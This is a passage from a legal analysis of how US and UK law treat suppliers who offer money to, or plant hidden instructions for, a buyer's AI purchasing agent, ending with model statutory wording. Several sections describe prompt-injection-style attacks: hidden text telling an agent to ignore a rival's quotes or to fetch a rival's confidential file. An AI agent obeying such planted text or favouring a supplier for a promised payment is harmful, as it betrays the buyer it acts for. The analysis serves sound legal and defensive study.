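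In version B, the provider itself takes the payment, so the prosecutor must show that the provider owed the chain a duty like an employee's. Evidence that the provider agreed to choose suppliers on the chain's behalf and under its control would help. Evidence that the chain trusted the provider and stopped comparing prices would help much less than in a civil claim, because the defense could raise the objection that succeeded in *Percoco*.

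The prosecution's best document would be a contract in which the provider agreed to act solely in the chain's interest and to take nothing from suppliers. It would serve the same purpose as FIFA's code in *Lopez*. The provider would reply that it broke an ordinary contract, which is not a crime, and would repeat Full Play's argument that private terms cannot create a criminal duty. That argument is weaker for a contract than for an internal code, since courts enforce contracts. But a court can enforce a promise without treating the promisor as a fiduciary.

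A provider's public claim to be impartial is a poor substitute for such a contract because it does not make the provider a fiduciary. The claim may still support a Travel Act charge through Pennsylvania's disinterested-selection offence. For this type of provider, the Travel Act is the better federal charge, even though its maximum sentence is lower.

The remaining theory rests on the services of the AI agent itself, and it is the only one available in version D if the supplier knew it was dealing with software. The chain received a kind of service from the agent, and the promise made that service worse. A prosecutor might also point to the agent's standing instructions, because a line such as "act only in the interest of the restaurant chain" is much like FIFA's rule of absolute loyalty.

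But FIFA's code applied to officials who already had a relationship of loyalty with their organisations and could be expected to obey the code or resign. The line in the agent's instructions only records what the chain wanted the software to do, as a thermostat setting records the temperature someone wants. It does not mean the software has accepted an obligation. The agent also gains nothing from the $25,000. The prosecutor would therefore have to ask the court to recognise both a new kind of fiduciary and a new kind of bribe.

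### Payments to the chain itself

In version E, the supplier pays the $25,000 to the chain as a rebate. In one form of version C, the supplier pays the money into a digital wallet that the chain owns and the agent can spend from. The closest precedent comes from the "Varsity Blues" scandal, in which wealthy parents got their children into American universities as fake athletic recruits.

Gamal Abdelaziz paid $300,000 to a foundation run by Rick Singer, an admissions consultant, after the University of Southern California (USC) accepted his daughter as a basketball recruit based on a false profile. John Wilson paid $220,000 in connection with his son's admission there. Singer passed $100,000 of Wilson's payment to the university's water polo team and apparently kept the rest. On appeal, the government did not argue that either parent meant the USC payments to go to a university employee personally.

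Judge Lynch's 2023 opinion in *United States v. Abdelaziz* vacated the defendants' honest-services convictions. The universities were the supposed victims of the scheme, and the court held that a payment to the party whose agent is disloyal is not a bribe under § 1346. The government could not cite any case before *McNally* that treated such a payment as a bribe. A 1984 version of the federal bank bribery statute expressly excluded payments to the bank itself, though Congress removed that wording in 1986.

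The prosecutors answered that the university staff benefited indirectly, because money for their programmes helped their careers. Lynch thought it "at best a stretch" to call that a private favour. Lynch's reasoning would also protect the supplier in version E if the chain's purchasing manager earned a bonus for collecting rebates. The manager would have a personal reason to prefer the more expensive cartons, but the supplier's money would still go to the chain.

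*Abdelaziz* favors the payer more than the state bribery statutes do, under which it matters whether the chain knew of the money and agreed to it. The payments in that case were not bribes under § 1346, even though the false athletic profiles had misled USC's admissions committee. By that reasoning, a rebate that nobody at the chain noticed is not honest-services fraud either. But the decision does not bind courts in New York, and Lynch called the question close.

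A later case from the same scandal is even more useful for analyzing the wallet. Prosecutors alleged that Jovan Vavic, who coached USC's water polo teams, took two kinds of bribe for helping to get false recruits admitted: about $119,000 in school fees for his sons, and payments to his team's account at USC. Judge Rikelman (2025), in *United States of America v. Jovan Vavic*, explained that the school fees could be a bribe under § 1346 but the payments to the team's account could not. Vavic raised money for that account and wanted it for his team, but the money belonged to USC, and both sides agreed that he had not misused it.

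A wallet owned by the chain resembles the team's account, even if only the AI agent ever spends from it, because ownership matters more than day-to-day control. The answer may change if the supplier meant the balance to benefit an employee or the provider, since either may owe the chain a duty.

Vavic got a new trial on the honest-services charge because the jury's general verdict did not show which kind of payment it had relied on. A prosecutor in the carton case could easily make the same mistake. If the supplier sends $15,000 to the chain and $10,000 to its employee, the jury should have to decide separately whether the $10,000 was a bribe. Otherwise, a conviction might not survive an appeal.

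The FIFA prosecutors ran a related risk. They charged the defendants with taking money and property as well as honest services, and presented evidence for both. But the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in its letter that both trial juries received instructions only on honest services. Where the chain overpaid by $40,000, prosecutors would be safer asking the jury for a separate finding on ordinary fraud.

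Both Varsity Blues appeals also involved 18 U.S.C. § 666, which punishes bribery connected with organisations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal funds. Lynch held that the section can cover a payment to the organisation itself, because it refers to a benefit given to "any person". But the payer must intend to influence an "agent" of the organisation, which § 666 defines as a person authorised to act for another. A hospital's AI purchasing agent does not meet that definition, even if the hospital receives enough federal funds to be covered.

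### Should § 1346 cover AI agents?

The best argument that section 1346 covers bribes aimed at AI agents starts with its text. The statute protects the right of "another" to honest services and does not require those services to come from an employee or even a person. As under New York's statute, a prosecutor could argue that a supplier's offer threatens the same interest whether a person or software compares the suppliers. In *Bahel*, the Second Circuit wrote that *Skilling* limited the nature of the offence, not the identity of the people involved.

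A prosecutor could add that a supplier in version D deserves little sympathy. The vagueness doctrine protects people who could not have known that their conduct was criminal. A supplier that tested its promise on a copy of the chain's agent knew that it was trying to corrupt a purchase.

The text of § 1346 alone no longer defines the crime. In *Skilling*, the Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading it to require a bribed fiduciary, and the textual argument works only if that requirement is removed. *Bahel* doesn't support removing it. The court there rejected the defendant's argument that § 1346 did not apply to foreign nationals, but he was still an employee who had taken bribes.

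It is also not enough that the supplier knew it was behaving badly. The parents in *Abdelaziz* had paid large sums in a scheme that used false athletic records, and the court expressly declined to approve of their conduct. It still concluded that an ordinary person would not have known that a payment to the university was a bribe of the kind § 1346 covers. It also invoked the rule of lenity because the government's theory had so little history behind it. Applying § 1346 to an offer made to software has even less history behind it, whereas courts before *McNally* had decided many cases about employees who steered business for money.

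A judge would also worry about how far a broader rule would reach. Lynch was concerned that the government's theory could criminalize parents who donate to a preschool hoping to get their child a place. A rule for AI agents would raise a similar concern about businesses that offer quick-order credits or pay for sponsored listings. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge most of these businesses, but the Court narrowed the statute in *Skilling* partly so that people would not have to depend on prosecutors' restraint.

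There is also no settled idea of what honest service from software would be. An honest human buyer tries to get the chain a good deal, and a jury can recognise one who stops trying because of a bribe. In the invented replay, the carton agent sometimes chose the more expensive supplier even when nobody had offered it anything. A prosecutor could prove that the promise made such choices more common, but would still have to explain which of them were dishonest.

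## Charges that do not depend on a disloyal human

A charge of ordinary wire fraud avoids the question of what honest service from software would be. The prosecutor must prove that someone schemed to get the restaurant chain's money through a material falsehood and used interstate wires to do it, but not that anyone owed the chain loyalty. The maximum sentence is the same as for honest-services fraud. However, an offer of money to win an order may not contain a falsehood, so this charge may not cover it.

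### The money the chain paid

Prosecutors must first identify what property the scheme aimed to take. The US Supreme Court narrowed what counts as property in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). Louis Ciminelli's construction company won a $750 million state-funded project in Buffalo after, according to prosecutors, he helped shape the bidding requirements in its favour. The prosecutors relied on the Second Circuit's "right to control" theory, which treated depriving a victim of "potentially valuable economic information" it needed for a spending decision as fraud. All nine justices rejected the theory because, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case, the right to control is not a traditional property interest.

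After *Ciminelli*, the prosecutor has to base a wire fraud charge on the money the chain paid for the cartons. The chain would certainly have wanted to know about the supplier's $25,000, but losing that information or a fair comparison between suppliers is not enough to support the charge.

*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) makes that easier. McDermott Will & Emery's *No Loss, No Problem* describes how an industrial painting company and its project manager won two contracts from Pennsylvania's transport department by making false statements about their bids. They had promised to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed the paperwork through. The painting was satisfactory, so they argued that the state had received what it paid for.

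The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions in *Kousisis v. United States*. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the victim in such a case is injured by spending money in reliance on lies, even if it nominally gets its money's worth. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025) notes that the money must still be "an object of the fraud", not just something that happened to change hands.

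In the carton case, that object is the whole $1,040,000, because the supplier wanted the order. If the supplier had matched its rival's $10.00 price and won by lying, the chain would have lost nothing on the price, but the prosecutor could still charge wire fraud. The $40,000 overpayment still helps with sentencing and restitution, and it makes the lie look more important to a jury. But the prosecutor does not need to prove, by rerunning the purchase, that the chain would have saved the $40,000.

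Fraud law therefore depends heavily on materiality, which separates lies that matter to a transaction from those that don't. Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* (2025) quotes the Court as calling the requirement "demanding". The Federal Docket's *Kousisis v. United States* summarises separate opinions in which Justice Thomas stressed that the Court had left the standard for materiality open, and Justice Gorsuch objected that the majority seemed to abandon fraud's historic requirement of an injury. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* calls the law of materiality "deeply unsettled".

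### Looking for a false statement

Version A, where the supplier pays the chain's employee, usually involves lies, because both have to hide the $25,000. A false consulting invoice or an incomplete conflict-of-interest form would help prove intent, but a lie told before the chain paid would be more useful to prosecutors. If the supplier had to declare that it had given nothing to the chain's staff, its false declaration would closely resemble the false bid in *Kousisis*.

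The supplier's price is a less promising basis for a fraud charge. Suppose its quotation described $10.40 as "our best price". The supplier had set aside 25 cents a carton for the employee, so it could evidently have accepted $10.15. But sellers routinely bluff about the lowest price they would take, and in *United States v. Weimert* (2016), the Seventh Circuit reversed the wire fraud convictions of a bank executive who had secured a share of a property sale for himself, because his deception concerned only the parties' negotiating positions.

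In version B, the provider may be the one who lied. If it told the chain that it never took money from suppliers when it had already agreed to take this supplier's $25,000, it deceived the human manager who chose the product. The chain's subscription fees are also property, so a prosecutor could charge the provider with obtaining them by fraud, without proving that the hidden preference changed any carton order or that the provider was a fiduciary.

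That charge could fail if the provider started taking money only after the chain subscribed, because its claim of neutrality would have been true when the original contract was made. The prosecutor would then need a false statement at renewal, or a later assurance that persuaded the chain to keep ordering through the agent. The supplier would be harder to prosecute than the provider, since it may not have known what the provider had told its customers.

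In version D, the case rests on the supplier's quotation, which promises the agent $25,000 for placing the order. If the supplier never meant to pay, the promise is false. The Supreme Court held in *Durland v. United States* (1896) that mail fraud covers promises the maker does not intend to keep, and the wire fraud statute expressly mentions false promises. Evidence could include an invoice with no allowance for the money, or earlier orders that the supplier won with the same promise and never paid for. Software cannot own $25,000, which also suggests that the supplier never expected to hand it over.

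A supplier that did mean to pay has a much better defence. The cartons exist, the price is accurate, and the $25,000 is in an account the agent could direct, so the agent made a bad choice on true information. A prosecutor could object that the supplier did not tell the chain's managers about the offer, but a seller normally has no general duty to disclose information to a buyer. Actively hiding the promise from human readers would be different, because fraud law has long treated deliberate concealment like a false statement.

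Oddly, a supplier that never intends to pay the reward it promises an AI agent is therefore easier to convict of wire fraud than one that does.

### Avraham Eisenberg and the word "borrow"

Even where there is a lie, the defence may argue that nobody believed it. Two recent prosecutions over automated trading systems come closest to testing this.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg obtained about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by code that anyone could use. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to raise the value of the platform's token, MNGO, then used contracts tied to that token as collateral to borrow other users' assets. Prosecutors said he never intended to return the assets. Eisenberg called it a legal trading strategy.

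A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions on venue grounds and acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors had argued that pressing the "borrow" button implied a promise to repay and an assurance that the collateral was valuable. The judge found no evidence that the platform required any promise. It had no terms of service and measured the collateral's market value itself, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

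In its appeal brief, filed on December 22, 2025, the government disputes both points. It says the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. It also compares Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, and notes that people controlled the code and paused the platform after the scheme. A limited search found no ruling on the appeal by early December 2026, so anyone relying on the acquittal should check its status.

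The carton supplier could use Eisenberg's argument if it meant to pay, because the agent, like Mango's code, acted on accurate information. The ruling is less helpful to a supplier that lied, because the quotation explicitly promised $25,000 and a court would not have to infer the promise from a button, as in Eisenberg's case. The ruling also does not establish that anything a program allows is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not apply Mango's own rules to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, but considered their effect on the wider market. A supplier that posts false reviews on independent websites, knowing that the chain's agent reads them, would have similar trouble blaming the agent's design.

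### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the unread lie

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two MIT-educated programmers, took about $25 million from the operators of automated trading bots in April 2023. The bots made money by placing trades immediately before and after other people's. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers attracted the bots with eight bait transactions, then sent a data summary with two false fields to a relay, a program that passes proposed blocks of transactions to the computers that confirm them. The relay gave the brothers early access to the bots' trades, which they replaced with their own.

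Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and two conspiracies. The jury deadlocked after three days of deliberation, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on every count.

Clarke found that the relay never checked the false fields, which therefore "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She described Ethereum, the network involved, as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not approve of the brothers' conduct. According to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, she said the issue was not whether their conduct was moral or broke some law that prosecutors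 had not charged.

The government can appeal Subramanian's decision but not Clarke's. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks, because a reversal would lead to a second trial. Eisenberg's jury had already convicted him, so a successful appeal would only restore its verdict. Clarke's reasoning still does not bind other judges.

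### Can anyone deceive software?

To deceive someone ordinarily means to make them believe something false, and it is unclear whether an AI model believes anything. The carton supplier might argue that its promise only changed the model's output, much as inserting a coin of the right weight makes a vending machine release a drink.

This argument has little support in American fraud law. When an applicant invents a salary on an online form and a program approves the loan, the lie has deprived the bank of money whether or not any employee read the form. In 2021, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Aleksandr Zhukov of wire fraud for using bots to imitate people viewing online advertisements. Software handled most of the transactions in that business. The victims were advertising companies, and prosecutors did not have to show that the companies' computers had beliefs.

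Neither cryptocurrency acquittal relied on the idea that software cannot be deceived. Judge Subramanian found no false statement, and Judge Clarke found one but concluded that it changed nothing. Her wording even treats a program as the "recipient" whose behaviour matters. That is consistent with *Kousisis*, in which, as Morgan Lewis notes, the Supreme Court judged materiality by a false statement's actual or likely effect on its recipient's behaviour. Britain's Fraud Act expressly covers false statements made to machines. US prosecutors have to argue that their statutes should be interpreted the same way, but that argument is fairly easy to make.

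The chain's decision to automate its buying supports these charges. If the agent's order is legally the chain's own act, as it is under the electronic-transactions statutes, then anyone who lies to the agent is also deceiving the chain.

A replay could provide unusually direct evidence of materiality. In the invented example, the supplier won far more often with the promise than without it, so the agent was responding to what the supplier wrote, unlike the relay. If the promise had made no difference, the defence would cite Clarke. The prosecutor would answer that under *Neder* a false statement only has to be capable of influencing the decision.

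But an AI agent's behaviour may be too sensitive a test of materiality. Allouah and colleagues found that even an honest rewording of a product's description can sharply raise its sales. Suppose that the carton supplier falsely claimed to be family-owned and a replay showed a large effect. A test based only on the recipient's behaviour would make the claim material, although few restaurant buyers would care who owned the supplier. A court should probably also ask whether a reasonable buyer, or this chain in its instructions to the agent, would have considered the claim important.

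Planted instructions raise a different difficulty, because a command is neither true nor false. The surrounding text often contains a lie, however. In the Indian manufacturer's case, the hidden guidance directed software to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable when they were not. If the text is only a command, the prosecutor can argue that its disguise falsely implies it came from the chain or the provider. In *McNally*, the Supreme Court also described fraud as depriving someone of something valuable by "trick, deceit, chicane or overreaching", which covers more than false statements. An offer of $25,000 made openly by the supplier involves no such disguise.

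The chain's market also differs from Ethereum as Clarke described it. The supplier was dealing with an identified customer under ordinary contract law, and probably under purchasing terms the chain had sent it.

### When planted text might be a computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, to further a fraud. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not when they use an open part for a bad purpose. The chain invites suppliers to send quotations, so a supplier that sends one is using a part of the system that is open to it, whatever the quotation says.

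The case changes if the text makes the agent open a file the supplier is not allowed to see, such as the rival's confidential quotation, and send it to the supplier. The supplier has then arguably used the agent as its instrument to enter a restricted area. The defence would reply that the agent had permission to read the file. That reply seems weak because the chain gave permission to its own software, not to a supplier, but the courts have not settled the point.

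Another part of the Act covers someone who knowingly transmits code, information or a command and intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program, so text that permanently altered the agent's stored preferences might qualify. It is much harder to call it damage if the text swayed one purchase and left the system unchanged, and a promise of money that the agent weighed in the ordinary way is almost certainly not damage.

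The chain could also sue under the Act, but usually only if it had at least $5,000 in qualifying losses within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing the agent counts toward that amount. The $40,000 overpayment may not, because *Van Buren* linked the Act's definition of loss to technological harm. Computer-crime law is therefore useful where the supplier tampered with the system or reached protected data, but it is poorly suited to punishing the bribe itself.

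### Payments to a buyer's intermediary

Section 2(c) of the Robinson-Patman Act, a federal competition statute from 1936, is the civil law that best fits version B. Congress was responding partly to large grocery chains, especially A&P, whose own buyers collected "brokerage" from suppliers. The section forbids a seller to pay a commission or other compensation to an "agent, representative, or other intermediary" who is acting for the buyer or is under the buyer's direct or indirect control, and it forbids the intermediary to accept it. It exempts payment for services rendered in connection with the sale.

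"Intermediary" is a more useful word than "fiduciary" for a provider of AI purchasing agents. The test under section 2(c) is whether the provider was in fact acting for the chain, so a contract that calls it a mere vendor carries less weight. Several federal courts have applied section 2(c) to commercial bribery. In *Blue Tree Hotels v. Starwood* (2004), the Second Circuit let hotel owners pursue a claim that Starwood, which managed their hotels and bought goods for them, had taken payments from the suppliers.

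An older case, *Biddle Purchasing Co. v. FTC* (1938), involved a business even more like a modern purchasing platform. The company sold its customers market information, placed their orders and collected brokerage from the sellers. The Second Circuit upheld an order against it even though it passed the brokerage on to its customers. Under bribery law, commissions are broadly safe once the chain has agreed to them and received the benefit, but *Biddle* suggests that section 2(c) can be stricter. Enforcement has been rare for decades, and a provider that does real work for the seller can rely on the services exception.

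A private plaintiff can recover three times its damages. If a court accepted the $40,000 overpayment as the measure of damages, the chain would receive $120,000, plus legal costs. The rival supplier could sue over its lost profit, though any private plaintiff must show the kind of injury that competition law exists to prevent. The section applies only to goods, such as cartons, and not to cloud computing or consultancy. The sale must generally cross state lines.

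The section is less helpful in the versions where only software was involved. Even if a court called the carton agent an "intermediary", the supplier must have paid or granted something of value, and in version D the supplier has only made a promise. In version C, the court would again have to decide who owned the wallet.

### Unfair competition, the FTC and AB 316

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without mentioning agents. In its earliest years, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated commercial bribery as an unfair method of competition. The agency could argue that a supplier competes unfairly when it secretly offers money to a customer's software, without deciding whether the software is a fiduciary or whether the promise was sincere. This is the best available claim against a supplier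 in version D that meant to pay, but it is untested and only the FTC can bring it. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) also made it harder for the agency to recover money for victims.

The FTC has a stronger case against a provider that sells its rankings. In 2020, it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, for $350,000. The agency alleged that LendEDU had advertised its rankings as objective while letting companies pay for better positions. A provider that advertised its AI purchasing agent as objective while selling its rankings would be open to much the same charge, especially if its customers were consumers or small businesses.

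Such a provider could expect little sympathy if it argued that its AI had acted alone. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, which makes companies answer for the agents they deploy, including a supplier whose AI sales software wrote the promise of $25,000. His position does not establish who is responsible when an outsider corrupts someone else's agent. Taken literally, it could even help the supplier, because it would make the carton order the chain's own decision.

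California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies a similar idea in civil law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provider in version B could not avoid a claim under California law by saying that its model came to prefer the supplier on its own. But the statute only removes a defence, so the chain must still prove a breach of contract, fraud or some other wrong. The provider may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that the chain was also at fault for letting orders go out unread.

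State unfair-competition laws vary. California's covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another statute, but private plaintiffs can get only restitution and injunctions. New York lets private plaintiffs sue over deceptive practices aimed at consumers, which makes its law a poor fit for a bulk order of cartons. A shopper whose personal AI agent steered purchases for a hidden commission would have a better claim than the chain.

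The rival supplier could also sue under state common law for interference with its likely sale. In New York, it would usually have to show that the winning supplier committed a crime or an independent civil wrong. That is simple to show if the winning supplier bribed the chain's employee. But if the winning supplier only made an honest offer to software, the argument is circular, because the rival has no wrong to cite apart from the offer itself.

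### The best charge or claim for each version

The table assumes that the chain did not agree to the payment, except in version E.

| Version | Best available charge or claim | Weakest element |
|---|---|---|
| A: employee paid | State commercial bribery, or the Travel Act or honest-services fraud in federal court | Proof that the money was meant to influence the employee, who may already have preferred the supplier |
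| B: provider chose suppliers for the chain and under its control | The same charges | Whether the provider was the chain's agent or fiduciary |
| B: provider falsely claimed to be impartial | Wire fraud against the provider | A specific claim that was false when the chain relied on it |
| B: neither of these | Civil claim under section 2(c) | Whether the provider was in fact acting for the chain, and the services exception |
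| C: employee or provider controlled the wallet | As for A or B | Tracing who could use the money, and why the supplier sent it |
| C: chain owned the wallet | Probably no criminal charge; possibly an FTC action | The money went to the supposed victim |
| D: supplier expected a human reader | State commercial bribery or attempt, with the Travel Act | What the supplier believed about who would read the quotation |
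| D: supplier expected software and never meant to pay | Wire fraud | Proof that the promise was false when made, and that it was material |
| D: supplier expected software and meant to pay | FTC action for unfair competition; in New York, an arguable commercial bribery charge | No false statement, and no person who took or could have taken a bribe |
| E: rebate to the chain | Usually none; a competing buyer that paid more might claim price discrimination | The chain knew of the money and received it |

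## How statutes and contracts could cover a bribed AI agent

A supplier that knows software will read its quotation, promises the AI purchasing agent $25,000 and means to pay has little to fear from current criminal law. It has told no lie, and no person took or could have taken a bribe. A legislature could respond in four ways:

- add automated purchasing systems to the statutory list of bribe recipients
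- make the payer guilty whether or not the recipient commits a crime
- impose a duty of loyalty on the providers of purchasing agents
- create an offence of secretly inducing an automated system to act against its principal.

### Amending the existing offences

Adding software to the list of recipients in a commercial bribery statute seems easiest. New York could insert "automated purchasing system" after "employee, agent or fiduciary" and borrow a definition from the federal E-SIGN Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the Act's definition of an "electronic agent" is broad enough to include modern AI agents. But the definition also covers ordinary checkout programs, which makes it too broad for a criminal statute, so a legislature would need to limit it to software that chooses suppliers for a buyer.

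The amendment would still not be enough on its own, because the carton agent receives no "benefit" as New York defines the word. The legislature would also have to provide that a benefit counts even if the recipient cannot own or enjoy it. In states that punish an offer only if accepting it would be a crime, another obstacle would remain, because software cannot commit a crime.

Making the payer's guilt independent of the recipient's would remove that last obstacle. It would also help convict a supplier that paid a provider whose managers honestly believed they owed the customer no loyalty. But the supplier must still have made its offer to someone or something on the list, so this change would not cover versions C and D unless the legislature also added software to the list. Neither amendment would cover version B if the provider is only a vendor.

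### A duty of loyalty for providers

Owens and Law want AI agents to meet the fiduciary standards that apply to lawyers, estate agents and financial advisers. For example, a travel assistant would have to find the cheapest flight that suited the user, even if another airline paid the assistant's maker a kickback. Owens and Law expect companies to object that nobody can guarantee loyalty in such complex systems, and they answer that this would be a reason not to deploy an agent rather than a reason to leave it unregulated.

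Other advocates say more explicitly that companies owe the duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes designing conversational assistants as fiduciaries that would have to disclose conflicts of interest and might refuse to advise if a conflict was serious enough. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes placing the duty on both the developer and the company that deploys the agent, within the scope of the task the user delegated. The proposal would start with consumer services in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose referral fees and revenue sharing, and could not materially harm users by steering them towards commercial partners.

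Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to find this duty in the common law, because the user rarely has the direct control that agency requires. Courts may be more likely to find it than they suggest when a provider buys in the chain's name and follows its instructions, but a statute would settle the question.

A statutory duty would matter most in version B. If the provider were a fiduciary by law, the supplier's $25,000 payment would fall much more clearly within New York's bribery offence, and prosecutors could argue that honest-services fraud applied too. Legislators should decide whether they want that result, because a duty they meant as consumer protection could otherwise expose providers to a federal charge that carries up to twenty years in prison.

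The duty would do little about versions C and D, where the provider knew nothing about the money. It might even encourage such offers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects sellers to try to influence agents instead of people if agents act solely in users' interests.

### Bills before Congress in 2026

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill with fiduciary-style duties, on July 21, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The June discussion draft from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), forbids an agent to manage a user's purchases in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, this clause has the same flaw as New York's definition, because a commission benefits the provider, not the software. Other, more useful clauses forbid foreseeable harm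 to the user and conduct that goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

Users could not waive these duties by contract or consent, which makes the draft stricter than bribery law. Even if the restaurant chain knowingly agreed to a supplier's commission, the arrangement might still violate the draft if it led the chain to pay 4% more.

The draft applies to agents on consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The summary from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes those customers as "individuals or businesses", so a chain that bought cartons on a very large marketplace might be covered, but one that collected quotations by email would not be. The FTC would enforce the duties through civil penalties against providers and platforms. The draft does not make it an offence for a supplier to try to bribe an agent.

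Representative Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require AI tools to disclose paid promotions and affiliate links in plain language that users can see without scrolling. An on-screen notice does not help if nobody is watching the screen, but the bill would also require the tools to keep the notice in saved or exported conversations, which could help an investigator later.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley was planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, which is a different problem from an outsider corrupting someone else's agent. A limited search found no 2026 bill that would extend a commercial bribery statute to software.

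### Britain's rule on lies told to machines

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 is a working model for an offence that doesn't require a human recipient. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. Section 2(5) extends this to a representation submitted to "any system or device" that handles communications, even if no person takes part.

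The government's explanatory notes, the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), give the example of someone making a representation to a machine by entering a number into a chip-and-PIN device. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had found it unclear whether a person could make a representation to a machine, but thought a provision on this unnecessary. The government included one anyway because it considered it artificial to distinguish a lie sent to software from a posted lie that no human being ever receives.

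The offence depends on what the defendant submitted, knew and intended, so Parliament did not have to decide whether a machine can believe anything. The intended gain or loss does not have to happen. The offence would cover a supplier that promised the carton agent $25,000 and never meant to pay, because the Act covers false statements about one's own state of mind. A supplier that meant to pay would fall outside it, so an American statute that copied only section 2(5) would not cover the most difficult form of version D.

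Section 4 of the same Act may be a better precedent for version B. It punishes people who dishonestly abuse a position in which they are expected to safeguard another's financial interests. The Law Commission thought most people in such positions would be fiduciaries but saw no reason to require that. A provider that chooses suppliers for a customer could hold such a position even if its contract calls it a vendor.

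### Model wording for a new offence

An American offence could follow section 2(5) in focusing on the defendant's conduct, but drop the requirement of a false statement. For example:

> (1) A person commits an offence if, intending to influence an automated purchasing system's choice of supplier and knowing that the principal has not given informed consent, the person:
>
> (a) gives, offers or promises a benefit for favouring a supplier, to the system or to anyone, other than the principal, who provides, configures or controls it; or
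>
> (b) hides from human readers an instruction for the system to ignore a rival's offer or the principal's instructions.
>
> (2) A person who accepts a benefit described in (1)(a), knowing its purpose and that the principal has not given informed consent, commits the same offence.
>
> (3) It is no defence that the system could not own or enjoy the benefit, or that the benefit or instruction did not change its choice.
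>
> (4) A discount, credit or rebate that the supplier offers to the principal as a term of the sale is not a benefit under this section.

The statute would define an automated purchasing system as software that selects a supplier for a principal without a person reviewing the selection. Informed consent would have to come from someone who had authority, had no share in the money, and knew who was paying, how much, and how the payment affected the choice.

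The wording refers to lack of consent rather than secrecy because the promise in version D is in the chain's inbox, so the supplier could say it was never secret. A supplier that sends such a promise unprompted knows that nobody at the chain has agreed to it.

Version C produces the most debatable result. If the chain turns out to own the wallet, the supplier has paid the supposed victim, and the court in *Abdelaziz* held that such a payment was not a bribe under the honest-services statute. The model wording would still cover the deposit if the supplier intended it as a reward for the agent and did not offer it to the chain as a term of the sale. A legislature could exempt all money that reaches the principal, but a supplier could then sway the agent with a deposit that no human buyer knew about.

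The table shows what each reform would add if a state adopted it alone.

| Reform | B: provider paid | C: wallet, and no person knew of the money | D: promise to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add software to the list of recipients | Nothing | Little, unless "benefit" also changes | Little, unless "benefit" also changes; some states would need to change the payer's offence too |
| Make the payer's guilt independent | Helps if the provider was an agent but did not knowingly break its duty | Nothing | Nothing |
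| Impose a duty of loyalty on providers | Supplies the missing fiduciary | Little | Little |
| Create the new offence | Covers payer and provider | Covers the payer, even if the chain owns the wallet | Covers the payer, whether or not it meant to pay |

The new state offence might not count as "bribery" under the Travel Act, so Congress would have to add it to that Act or pass a federal version to be sure of federal coverage.

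### Testing the wording on ordinary selling

The offence would not apply to a supplier that buys an advertisement on a trade website, because the website does not control the chain's agent. This would be true even if the agent read the advertisement and bought the cartons because of it. The offence would apply if the website also provided the agent and the fee bought a better position in the agent's ranking, unless the chain gave informed consent. Sponsored results shown to a shopper would fall outside the offence because the shopper reviews them and makes the final choice, though consumer law would still apply.

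The model wording also does not cover ordinary search optimisation. A supplier that rewrites a product description to appeal to AI agents gives no benefit and hides no instruction. A ban on all hidden text would be far too broad, because web pages often contain text that most customers never see, such as image descriptions for blind users. A ban on all hidden instructions would also be too broad, because even a hidden button label that reads "Buy now" is an instruction of a kind. The only hidden instructions the model wording covers are those to ignore a rival or the principal.

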